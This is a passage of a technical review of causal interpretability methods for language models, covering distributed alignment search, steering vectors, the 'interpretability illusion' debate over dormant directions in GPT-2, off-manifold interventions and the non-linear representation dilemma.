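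How well DAS works also depends on the layer and the source sentence. In Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers, DAS swapped countries best at layers 18 and 19 when the source was a question about a different attribute. When the source was an ordinary Wikipedia sentence that mentioned a city, accuracy was generally lower, and the signal was clearest at the city's last token in the middle layers.

Sparse autoencoder features beat plain dimensions by a single point in two of the six comparisons and lost in the other four. The 2024 study had put these features at a disadvantage by choosing them with a classifier, according to how well they predicted the attribute, and by replacing the original state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. *MIB* instead chose features by the effect of swapping them and added the reconstruction error back, but the features still did no better than plain dimensions.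 Better autoencoders may narrow the gap. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 and found that the Matryoshka type, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, scored best on RAVEL. However, they compared autoencoders with one another, so their result doesn't establish that any of them would match DAS.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that one team in the follow-up competition improved the scores for Llama-3.1 by adding a squashing function (tanh) to DAS. The scores rose by 6 points to 89% for continent, by 15 points to 79% for country and by 9 points to 79% for language. Adding a small neural network as well gave almost the same results. On the carry in addition problems, the version with only tanh scored 65%, the same as DAS.

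The organisers repeat the usual warning about flexible maps. They say the small network operates only during training. If that is true of all the additions, the warning applies less, because the final test would swap ordinary directions. The simpler version performed equally well, which also suggests that the gain came from something other than flexibility.

### What a steering vector would have to do

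One could run the same test on an additive vector. The obvious vector for moving Paris to Japan is the average state for Japanese cities minus the average state for French ones. Suppose a state has one coordinate for country and one for language, both 0 for every French city and 1 for every Japanese city. The vector is then (1, 1). Adding it to Paris changes both the country and the language, so Cause is 100% and Isolate is 0%.

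Averaging over more cities would not help, because country and language go together in nearly all of them. The researcher would need contrasts between cities in different countries that share a language, such as Madrid and Mexico City. Such pairs exist for Spanish, but there are almost none for Japanese. Training a vector by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the other answers, could avoid the problem as MDAS does.

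The vector would also have to suit the city it edits. "Japan minus France" is the right change for Paris but the wrong one for Rome, and it would overshoot on Tokyo. An edit of the form

h + μ(target country) − μ(current country)

where μ is the average state for a country's cities, avoids this. It needs no adjustable strength and does nothing when the two countries are the same. The edit to the hidden bit had this form and passed a strict test. For cities, a fair comparison with DAS would use unfamiliar cities and ask about every attribute after each edit.

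Existing evaluations of steering measure side effects more loosely. Billa raised the probability of a target continent by 77 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a difference of means, so this kind of fact is easy to steer. But Billa measured side effects on 50 unrelated prompts, and a vector that changed a city's country and language along with its continent could still do well on that measure.

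*SteeringSafety* (2025) does test for effects on related behaviour, though its targets are broad tendencies such as refusal and bias. It divides each edit's effect on the target by its effect on other behaviours. For refusal, difference of means was among the best methods, but it always disturbed social behaviours. Methods with the same target can also have different side effects. When the aim was to reduce one kind of fabricated answer in Llama-3.1-8B, steering along a principal component also reduced a second kind, while contrastive activation addition, which uses a difference of means, made the second kind worse.

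An edit that barely works can score well on a ratio like this if its side effects are even smaller. One method scored above 7 for bias in two models despite having little effect on bias. An edit that does nothing can also get about half the maximum score on RAVEL's average, which is a good reason to report Cause and Isolate separately.

### Declaring the answers instead of an algorithm

DAS normally needs a full algorithm to supply the right answer for every swap. In Muratore and Mathis's method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), the investigator only needs to specify a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

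The main example is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the answer is C. The variable is the position of the right option, and the declared list is the four labels in order. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the other labels 0.05 each, the four probabilities sum to 0.85. Dividing each by 0.85 gives a reading of about (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which is a distribution over positions.

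Usually, the base should take on the source's reading after a swap. For example, if the source is a question labelled K, B, Q and D whose right answer is the fourth option, the model should now answer the coconut question with A, the label of that question's fourth option. PSI pairs questions at random and uses gradient descent to learn a subspace that has this effect when swapped. For RAVEL, the base should take on the source's reading only if it asks about the attribute being swapped, and should otherwise keep its own.

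Training the multiple-choice version doesn't require the correct answers, except that the main experiments drop questions the model gets wrong. Other variables require more knowledge of the task. For the carry in 47 + 28, the declared answers are 75 with the carry and 65 without it, and writing that list requires knowing how a carry changes a sum.

At its best layer, PSI matched or beat the published DAS scores for all but two of the multiple-choice and addition variables, where it fell short by about a point, though it had trained for longer and on more data. When training length and data were equal, PSI scored 90.2% and DAS 91.7% on one multiple-choice variable in Gemma-2 2B, a difference close to the variation between runs. On RAVEL, PSI scored 1 to 7 points below DAS for all three attributes in both models. Muratore and Mathis attribute this gap to vague readings. For continents, the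 model's top-ranked entry in the declared list was correct on only 44% of prompts.

Training on the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, helps a method reproduce the model's mistakes, which it should do if the aim is to find out what the model computes. Muratore and Mathis tested this on school science questions, using source questions that Gemma-2 2B had answered incorrectly. After a swap, the model gave the source's wrong answer to the base question in 86% of cases with PSI, which trains on the model's own answers, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on correct answers.

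### Requesting an answer without a source

Because the declared list gives the readings a known meaning, PSI can also steer. The edit is

h + Pz, with z = G[ℓ(q*) − ℓ(q)]

Here the columns of P span the learned subspace, q is the model's current reading, q* is the requested one, ℓ converts a reading to log-odds, and G is a learned matrix. The intervention adds a vector that depends on the input and is zero when q already equals q*.

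Muratore and Mathis trained the subspace and G together. On new multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2 2B gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time without a source prompt. For the carry in addition, the rate was 63.7%, compared with 50.8% for interchanges with a real source and 50% for guessing. Joint training lowered interchange accuracy on the multiple-choice test by 1.9 points, so the best subspace for control was slightly worse for locating the variable.

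This success shouldn't count as further proof that the subspace holds the position of the right option. The same kind of controller achieved 81.7% in a subspace found by DAS and 83.9% in one made of principal components, which a researcher can compute without specifying any variable. The controller could also make edits that may be larger than most swaps produce. Muratore and Mathis capped the edit at a high percentile of the distances between natural states, but in the multiple-choice test they measured those distances over the whole state. They confined the edit to 16 dimensions, where natural differences are likely to be smaller.

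They measured side effects as shifts in the probabilities of tokens outside the declared list. They tested the controller only on the multiple-choice and addition variables, so it is not known whether it could change Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French.

### How much of the algorithm a high score confirms

Muratore and Mathis justify dropping the algorithm by pointing out that it affects IIA only through its outputs, so a list of expected outputs would work equally well. A high IIA therefore supports every algorithm that would have produced the same list.

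The algorithm for the multiple-choice test finds the position of the right option and then reads off its label. In *MIB*, the first step is just a table that maps questions to positions. A perfect score would be good evidence that the chosen subspace controls which position the model answers from. But it wouldn't show how the model matched "brown" to the second option, because any method of matching them would give the same outputs after a swap.

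Inner steps can still be tested. The chain and the separate look-ups predict different languages for Paris after a swap of countries, so IIA can distinguish them. Swapping more variables, alone and together, adds more predictions on which algorithms can differ. The evidence supports only the steps that a tested swap would have shown to be wrong if they were. Writing out further steps in the algorithm adds no evidence.

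The choice of pairs matters for the same reason, as a result in *MIB* shows. When the two sums in each pair differed only in whether there was a carry, DAS seemed to find a carry variable in the middle layers of Llama-3.1. For example, if the base is 17 + 25 = 42 and the source is 11 + 21 = 32, copying the carry should change the answer to 32, but so should copying the tens digit of the source's answer. If the source is instead 30 + 47 = 77, copying the carry should still give 32, while copying the tens digit should give 72. On randomly chosen pairs like this one, the supposed carry variable failed completely, so it was probably the tens digit of the answer.

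A variable that passes on varied pairs may still have a narrower role than its name suggests. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option on questions with capital letters as labels, then changed the labels without retraining. With lower-case letters, swaps gave the predicted answer every time. When the base question had numbered options, they did so in only 45% to 49% of cases, compared with about 32% with no edit. The model answered 95% of numbered questions correctly, so it must rely at least partly on something other than the subspace that both methods, PSI and DAS, had found. The two methods gave similar results.

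## Predicting a name: a patch that works through an unused direction

A subspace can pass an interchange test even though the model doesn't normally use it. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) trained a direction in a layer that contributes almost nothing to this task, yet the direction seemed to hold one of the task's variables.

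### How GPT-2 chooses between the names

Makelov and colleagues relied on an earlier analysis of the attention heads that do this task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) detect which name has occurred twice. These heads write a signal into the residual stream at the last token, and the signal's value depends on whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, attend to the name in the other position and copy that name to the output. The signal has only two values, so a single direction could carry it.

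The high-level model therefore has one variable, the position of the repeated name, and it returns the name in the other position. In the example, John is second, so the answer is Mary. The source input is the same sentence with the names in the order "John and Mary", so John is first and the answer is still Mary. If an interchange copies only the position, the model should complete the original sentence with its second name, John. Neither input produces that answer without the interchange, so this prediction is as strict as the prediction of 14 in the adding example.

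The main measure was the logit difference, the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score. It averaged about 3.5 before any edit, which means odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name over the repeated one. A swap's success was measured as the percentage by which it lowered this difference. At 100% the two names score equally on average, and above 100% the repeated name scores higher. Makelov and colleagues also measured how often the model predicted the repeated name after a swap, which is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

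### Two useless directions with a useful sum

Makelov and colleagues explain the problem with a network that has three hidden numbers. For an input x, the network computes

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

so it returns x. The first number varies with the input, but the output ignores it, which makes h₁ a *disconnected* direction. The second has the largest weight in the output but is always zero, so h₂ is a dormant direction. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

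Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Their states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). We swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The states differ by 4/√2 along v, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base state.

| Part copied from the source | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
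| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along v has exactly the same effect on the output as patching along h₃. The difference in h₁ sets the size of the edit, and v puts half of that difference into h₂, where it affects the output. A patch along a dormant direction alone has no difference to copy, but mixing in a direction that varies supplies one. The spurious gender variable in *Parasite Features* arose from the same arithmetic.

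If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A method that searches for the largest effect will therefore tend towards an equal mixture of the two directions.

The table also suggests a check. Copying h₁ and h₂ completely has no effect, although copying one direction within them does.

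### A direction in the wrong layer

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 of GPT-2 lies between the heads that write the position signal and most of the heads that read it. The earlier analysis found that this MLP contributes little. It expands the residual stream's 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden ones, then multiplies these by an output matrix to get back to 768. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, all of them disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on the MLP's output.

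Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction in these hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both using new names, objects and places and a new sentence template. Then they split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't, and swapped activations along each part separately.

| Part swapped at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
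|---|---|---|
| MLP, all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, the part of it that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, the part of it that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, the remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

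Patching along the learned MLP direction cuts the logit difference nearly in half, yet patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. Most of the direction's effect disappears without its disconnected part, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. The three-number network shows the same pattern, with h₃ in the role of the residual stream. The two parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal lengths the theory predicts. The disconnected part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the other part does.

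A larger subspace did not solve the problem. With 100 dimensions, the fall in the MLP was 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 directions into its two parts and swapped all 200 together, so that each part took on its own source value. This reduced the fall to 17%. The same procedure in the residual stream left the effect intact, at 200% compared with 190%.

Another possible explanation for these results is that the MLP contains two real position signals that normally cancel out, and swapping one of them upsets the balance. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this for any single layer, but they consider it unlikely. Their argument implies that almost any MLP between the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it will contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers held real signals that cancel.

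They also trained a new direction in a copy of the MLP with random weights of similar size. They added only the change that the swap caused in this random layer's output to the real layer's output. The new direction had an even larger effect than the original. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so whether such a direction exists depends mainly on where the layer is in the network.

### Why they accept the other direction

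Makelov and colleagues do accept the learned direction in the residual stream. Patching the whole state there works, and removing the direction's unread part makes little difference. The direction also lines up with the gradient of the later heads' attention, which is the direction that most strongly shifts that attention from one name to the other. The cosine between the two is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a typical pair of random directions. The heads that write the position signal also write to the learned direction.

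Where the patch is applied also matters, because everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token has to pass through the residual stream there. No signal at that token can bypass a patch to the residual stream the way it can bypass an MLP. They therefore recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream, and checking how a direction works as well as how it affects the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) searches the residual stream, as they recommend, and also chooses subspaces that are nearly independent of one another, so that values from different inputs combine more naturally.

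One weakness of the residual-stream evidence is its narrow definition of "read". Every direction there can affect at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted as "read" only what three of the name-copying heads use to direct their attention. Patching the learned direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, attribute this common result largely to the training objective.

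### Editing facts

The same problem affects research on where models store facts. In the larger GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in MLP layers so that patching along them changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

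ROME, a method for editing facts, makes a small permanent change to one MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues found that, in layers 20 to 35, this change is nearly equivalent to an edit along one direction of the MLP's hidden activations. Without its disconnected part, that edit barely raised the probability of the new answer. This explains the earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. It is fine for an editing method to use a dormant pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

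### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the result as a discovery about distributed representations.

Their main objection is that the test for an illusion also classifies good directions as illusory. Everyone accepts h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), in the three-number network. But it is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues swap along the second part alone, with base 1 and source 5, and get 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would classify h₃ as illusory.

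That figure depends on scaling. The interchange formula requires a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If it is rescaled to length one, as in the experiments on GPT-2, the swap changes the state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so the whole effect remains. A footnote in the reply mistakenly says that rescaling would make the loss larger. However, the part of v that affects the output lies along the same line, so it also gives 5. Both directions therefore pass the test, and the test can't distinguish them in this network.

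The test does distinguish them if h₁ and h₂ count as one component and h₃ as a path around it. The output then depends on v only through h₂, and swapping h₂ does nothing. GPT-2 has this arrangement, since the residual stream carries the position signal past the MLP. Whether v is spurious therefore depends on where one draws the boundaries between components.

Wu and colleagues point out that one can rotate the network's axes so that v carries the input, and they compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues give such a rotation themselves, but they argue that doing the same in GPT-2 would mix the MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream, even though attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. Causal abstraction has no preferred axes, so the case for respecting the boundaries between components has to come from other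 evidence. The best such evidence is the experiment with random weights, which Wu and colleagues don't address.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by logit difference. By IIA, the MLP direction succeeded in only 4.2% of swaps, although GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference would fall by about 50% but the model's answer would stay the same. The warning is fair, but it is a weak criticism of this experiment, because the odds started at about 33 to 1 and a 46.7% fall in logit difference takes them to roughly 6 to 1.

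A low IIA doesn't prove that a component is uninvolved either. In their reply, Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, and IIA was 0% for every head. But the combined score fell most when they left out either of two heads that carry the position signal. Makelov and colleagues had preferred the logit difference because several components share the signal, and one of them may be unable to change the answer alone.

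The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that this tests only a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness because it used new sentences for testing.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main contrast, an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and agree that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, had helped write parts of the original article and is an author of its 2024 conference version, according to the reference list of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). The two sides differ over whether a direction that works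 only by mixing disconnected and dormant parts should count as structure in the model. Makelov and colleagues have the better evidence on whether GPT-2 uses this MLP to track the position of a name, though a researcher who required a high IIA would not have claimed that it does.

### States that no input produces

No input can produce the state (3, 2, 1) in the small network, since every natural state has the form (x, 0, x). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that partial swaps generally produce such states, with or without a dormant direction.

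Their simplest proof uses a disc. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Let the base be the top of the disc, (0, r), and the source its right-hand edge, (r, 0). Copying the first coordinate gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41r

so the edited state is outside the disc. Swaps never leave the natural set only if each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the other coordinates are. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The proof guarantees that some pairs produce an unnatural state, but not that many do. Whole-state patching avoids the problem at the patched site, because it inserts a complete natural state.

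Grant and colleagues then measured the departures for three common methods:

- For mean-difference patching, they added a difference of means to states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a task where the model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity.
- For sparse autoencoders, they replaced 2,000 states from layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions.
- For DAS, they repeated the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca's price task and compared 1,000 swapped states with natural ones.

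They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural states also differ a little, so they used the distance between two such samples as a baseline. All three methods produced distances above this baseline. Very long steering vectors, such as the function vectors that worked best, presumably produce much larger distances.

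### Harmless and pernicious departures

An unnatural state doesn't necessarily invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states *harmless* to many claims if it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation. They call it *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. The same departure may matter for a claim about one component but not for a claim about the whole network.

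They illustrate the pernicious case with a network of three units, each of which outputs zero when its total is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns a state to class A if the units sum to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

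| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the difference of means makes the model output A for both B states. For the first B state, the edit works only through u₃, which is zero on every natural state. For the second, it works through u₁, which also identifies the first natural A state. The two cases can't be distinguished from the outputs alone.

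The same edit may have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The first edited state switches from class A to C once that value reaches 0.75, but none of the four natural states becomes C until it exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

### Reducing the departures

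To keep swaps closer to natural states, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss:

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the state after the swap, and h* is the average of natural states that have the combination of values the swap should produce. The term is smallest when the two vectors are equal. In the Alpaca experiment, giving this term a small weight brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

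They tested a version that covers only the causal directions on an artificial problem with ten classes arranged in a two-by-five grid. Training the alignment on this term alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and gave an IIA of 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The alignment also transferred better to classes outside its training set. Across 30 training runs, those with smaller departures tended to transfer better, and the size of the departure accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer accuracy.

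This remedy needs natural examples of the combination that an edit creates, so it could not help with an edit that puts a French-speaking Paris in Japan. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural states identifies the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway was inactive on every test prompt, and they switched it off to check whether a successful edit had depended on it. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the edits that succeeded through a planted pathway. Those edits were, if anything, closer to natural states than the sound ones.

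DAS found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it with the more visible kinds of pathway in place, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, a training penalty on unnatural activity in the layers after the edit reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. Checking what an edit does later in the network seems more useful than checking how far it moves the edited state.

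In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but the edits were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer problems. The check can also miss a pathway whose units all stay within range. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject–verb agreement at the final token depended on abnormal activity in later layers.

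### Steering along a curve

Additive steering can also push activations outside the states the model naturally produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 activations for each answer. The averages for the seven days lie in order around a loop. Months also form a loop, while letters and ages lie along open curves.

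A straight line between two days cuts across the loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only about 0.22 of a radius from the centre, far from any day. Manifold steering follows the curve instead. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) Wurgaft and colleagues fit a smooth curve s through the averages, so that s(u) is the activation at position u along it. The two kinds of path from h₀ to h₁ are

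straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two endpoints on the curve. At each of 50 points along a path, they replaced the model's activation with the one on the path and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers, averaged over 16 prompts.

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any of the concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues measured these departures by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary answer probabilities and adding up how far each path's outputs were from that curve.

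| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Outputs on the curved paths were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones. Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the test by searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than straight lines did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. The researchers confined this search to 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve, which may have made agreement easier.

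The method also works on surfaces. In one task, the model read a random walk over arbitrary words laid out on a five-by-five grid. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted position along that axis, with little effect on the other. In a small video model of a car climbing a hill, steering along curved paths produced smooth motion, while straight paths produced blurred frames.

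Both kinds of path start and end at the same averages of natural states, so they differ only in between. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" gains nothing from the curve. The edit is also closer to whole-state patching with an averaged source than to adding a fixed vector at an adjustable strength. It requires a concept whose values have a known order, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether refusal or sycophancy has a comparable shape.

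They suggest that positions on curves fitted to natural activations could serve as the variables of a causal abstraction, because the fitting would limit how much structure an alignment map could add that isn't in the model. Their experiments don't test this yet, since every edit changed the answer directly. For the weekday question, such a test would change the model's representation of "four" or "Monday" and let the model compute the new day.

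## Random networks that pass when the mapping is unrestricted

The days of the week lie on a loop in Llama's activations, so no straight direction describes them well. Findings like this are a reason to search for variables using curved coordinates as well as straight ones. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three colleagues prove that if the coordinates may bend in any way, then under mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. In experiments, they also fitted algorithms to networks with random weights.

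### What an unrestricted map can do

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. As in distributed alignment search (DAS), the experimenter copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, then converts the resulting code c back into an activation:

h_new = φ⁻¹(c)

In DAS, the mapping φ is a rotation, so the edited state is the base state plus part of the difference between the source and base states. If φ can be any invertible function, the edited state could be almost any activation.

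The theorem guarantees that some φ makes every interchange give the output the algorithm predicts. It has five assumptions:

1. *Countable inputs.* One could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, because every text is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
2. *No lost information.* Different inputs never produce the same state at any layer. The team proves that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights.
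3. *Reachable answers.* At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
4. *Enough room.* The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. *Competence.* The network answers every input correctly.

Large language models can easily meet these assumptions, except perhaps perfect competence. A model's final layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, which would break the assumption of reachable answers, but this seems rare in practice.

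### Why the proof works

In the earlier example, a network adds three numbers, with (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. If we number all the inputs, these two might be numbers 17 and 42. For simplicity, we assume the state has two coordinates. Since no two inputs share a state, φ can rewrite each input's state so that both coordinates hold that input's number. The base's state becomes (17, 17) and the source's becomes (42, 42).

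We can let the first coordinate stand for S, the sum of the first two numbers, because an input's number determines the input and therefore S. Copying that coordinate from source to base gives the code (42, 17).

No input has this code, so whoever constructs φ can choose which activation it stands for. The code identifies both inputs, and the algorithm's answer for this swap is 9 + 5 = 14, so the constructor picks an activation that makes the network output 14. At least one exists because we assumed reachable answers. Tiny changes to that activation leave the output at 14, so enough nearby activations exist to give every other code with that answer its own activation.

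A different algorithm adds the last two numbers first. Its intermediate sum on the source is 11, so the same swap should give 1 + 11 = 12. Another φ can assign (42, 17) to an activation from which the same network outputs 12. Each φ is a lookup table that already contains the answers of the algorithm being tested.

An interchange is normally a strict test because two real inputs determine what goes into the state. An unrestricted map removes that constraint. The inserted coordinates still come from a real input, but the map determines the resulting activation separately for each pair of inputs.

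The proof requires the network to give correct answers only on runs where the swap changes nothing, because φ cannot affect those runs. A network that fails the task could therefore still pass on nearly all swaps that do change something.

### Three maps for the equality task

The theorem doesn't show that such a map can be found with finite data. To test this, the team returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons and compared three kinds of map. The non-linear one was a reversible neural network, whose calculation can run backwards. The table gives the results for the algorithms that use one or both equality relations.

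| Map | Where it looks for a variable | Interchange accuracy (IIA) in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Groups of neurons | Generally the lowest |
| Linear (as in DAS) | Straight subspaces | High in layer 1, much lower in layer 3 |
| Non-linear | Curved coordinates | Near-perfect in all three layers |

The linear results match those of Geiger and colleagues, who found the relations in the first layer but not the third. Their finding now seems to show where the relations are linearly accessible, since a non-linear map can either recover them from the third layer too or compute them itself.

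When the network's weights were random, the most complex map still reached over 80% IIA on swaps it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the map can do much of the computing itself. As the network was trained, the IIA of simpler maps gradually rose to match that of the most complex one.

No map worked for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed around 50% even with the non-linear map, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. The team suspected that their map was too small. When trained on 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those same swaps, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55%.

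The information was still in the network, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs produced the same state. But training had moved some states closer together. In the third layer, the closest states from inputs that agreed on both relations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that did not. A map of limited size can separate the second kind of pair more easily. So a flexible map with limited capacity still reveals something about the network, though it is hard to say how much.

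### Names in untrained language models

The team then tested Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, on predicting which of two names comes next. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They swapped half of the rewritten coordinates in a middle layer.

With the non-linear map, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models had learned nothing. The map also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which cannot do the task, but IIA was lower than in their untrained versions. The team suggests that the states of small models move closer together late in training, which makes the inputs harder to tell apart.

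Across checkpoints of the 410M model, the result depended on the map. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including those from before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

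This is the best evidence in the study for preferring linear maps. The team shares the intuition that they are preferable but says it cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may be computing part of the task themselves.

### Which data to hold out

All these scores come from sentences the map had not seen in training. Testing on held-out data is the usual way to catch a map that has memorised its answers, but it did not reveal the problem here.

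However, the same names appeared in both the training and test sets. When the team used entirely different names for each set, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410M model but still aligned perfectly with the trained one. The linear map's accuracy on the trained model was reasonably high. The map for the untrained model had probably learned to recognise particular names from their random codes. The trained model has its own record of the order, which does not depend on the particular names.

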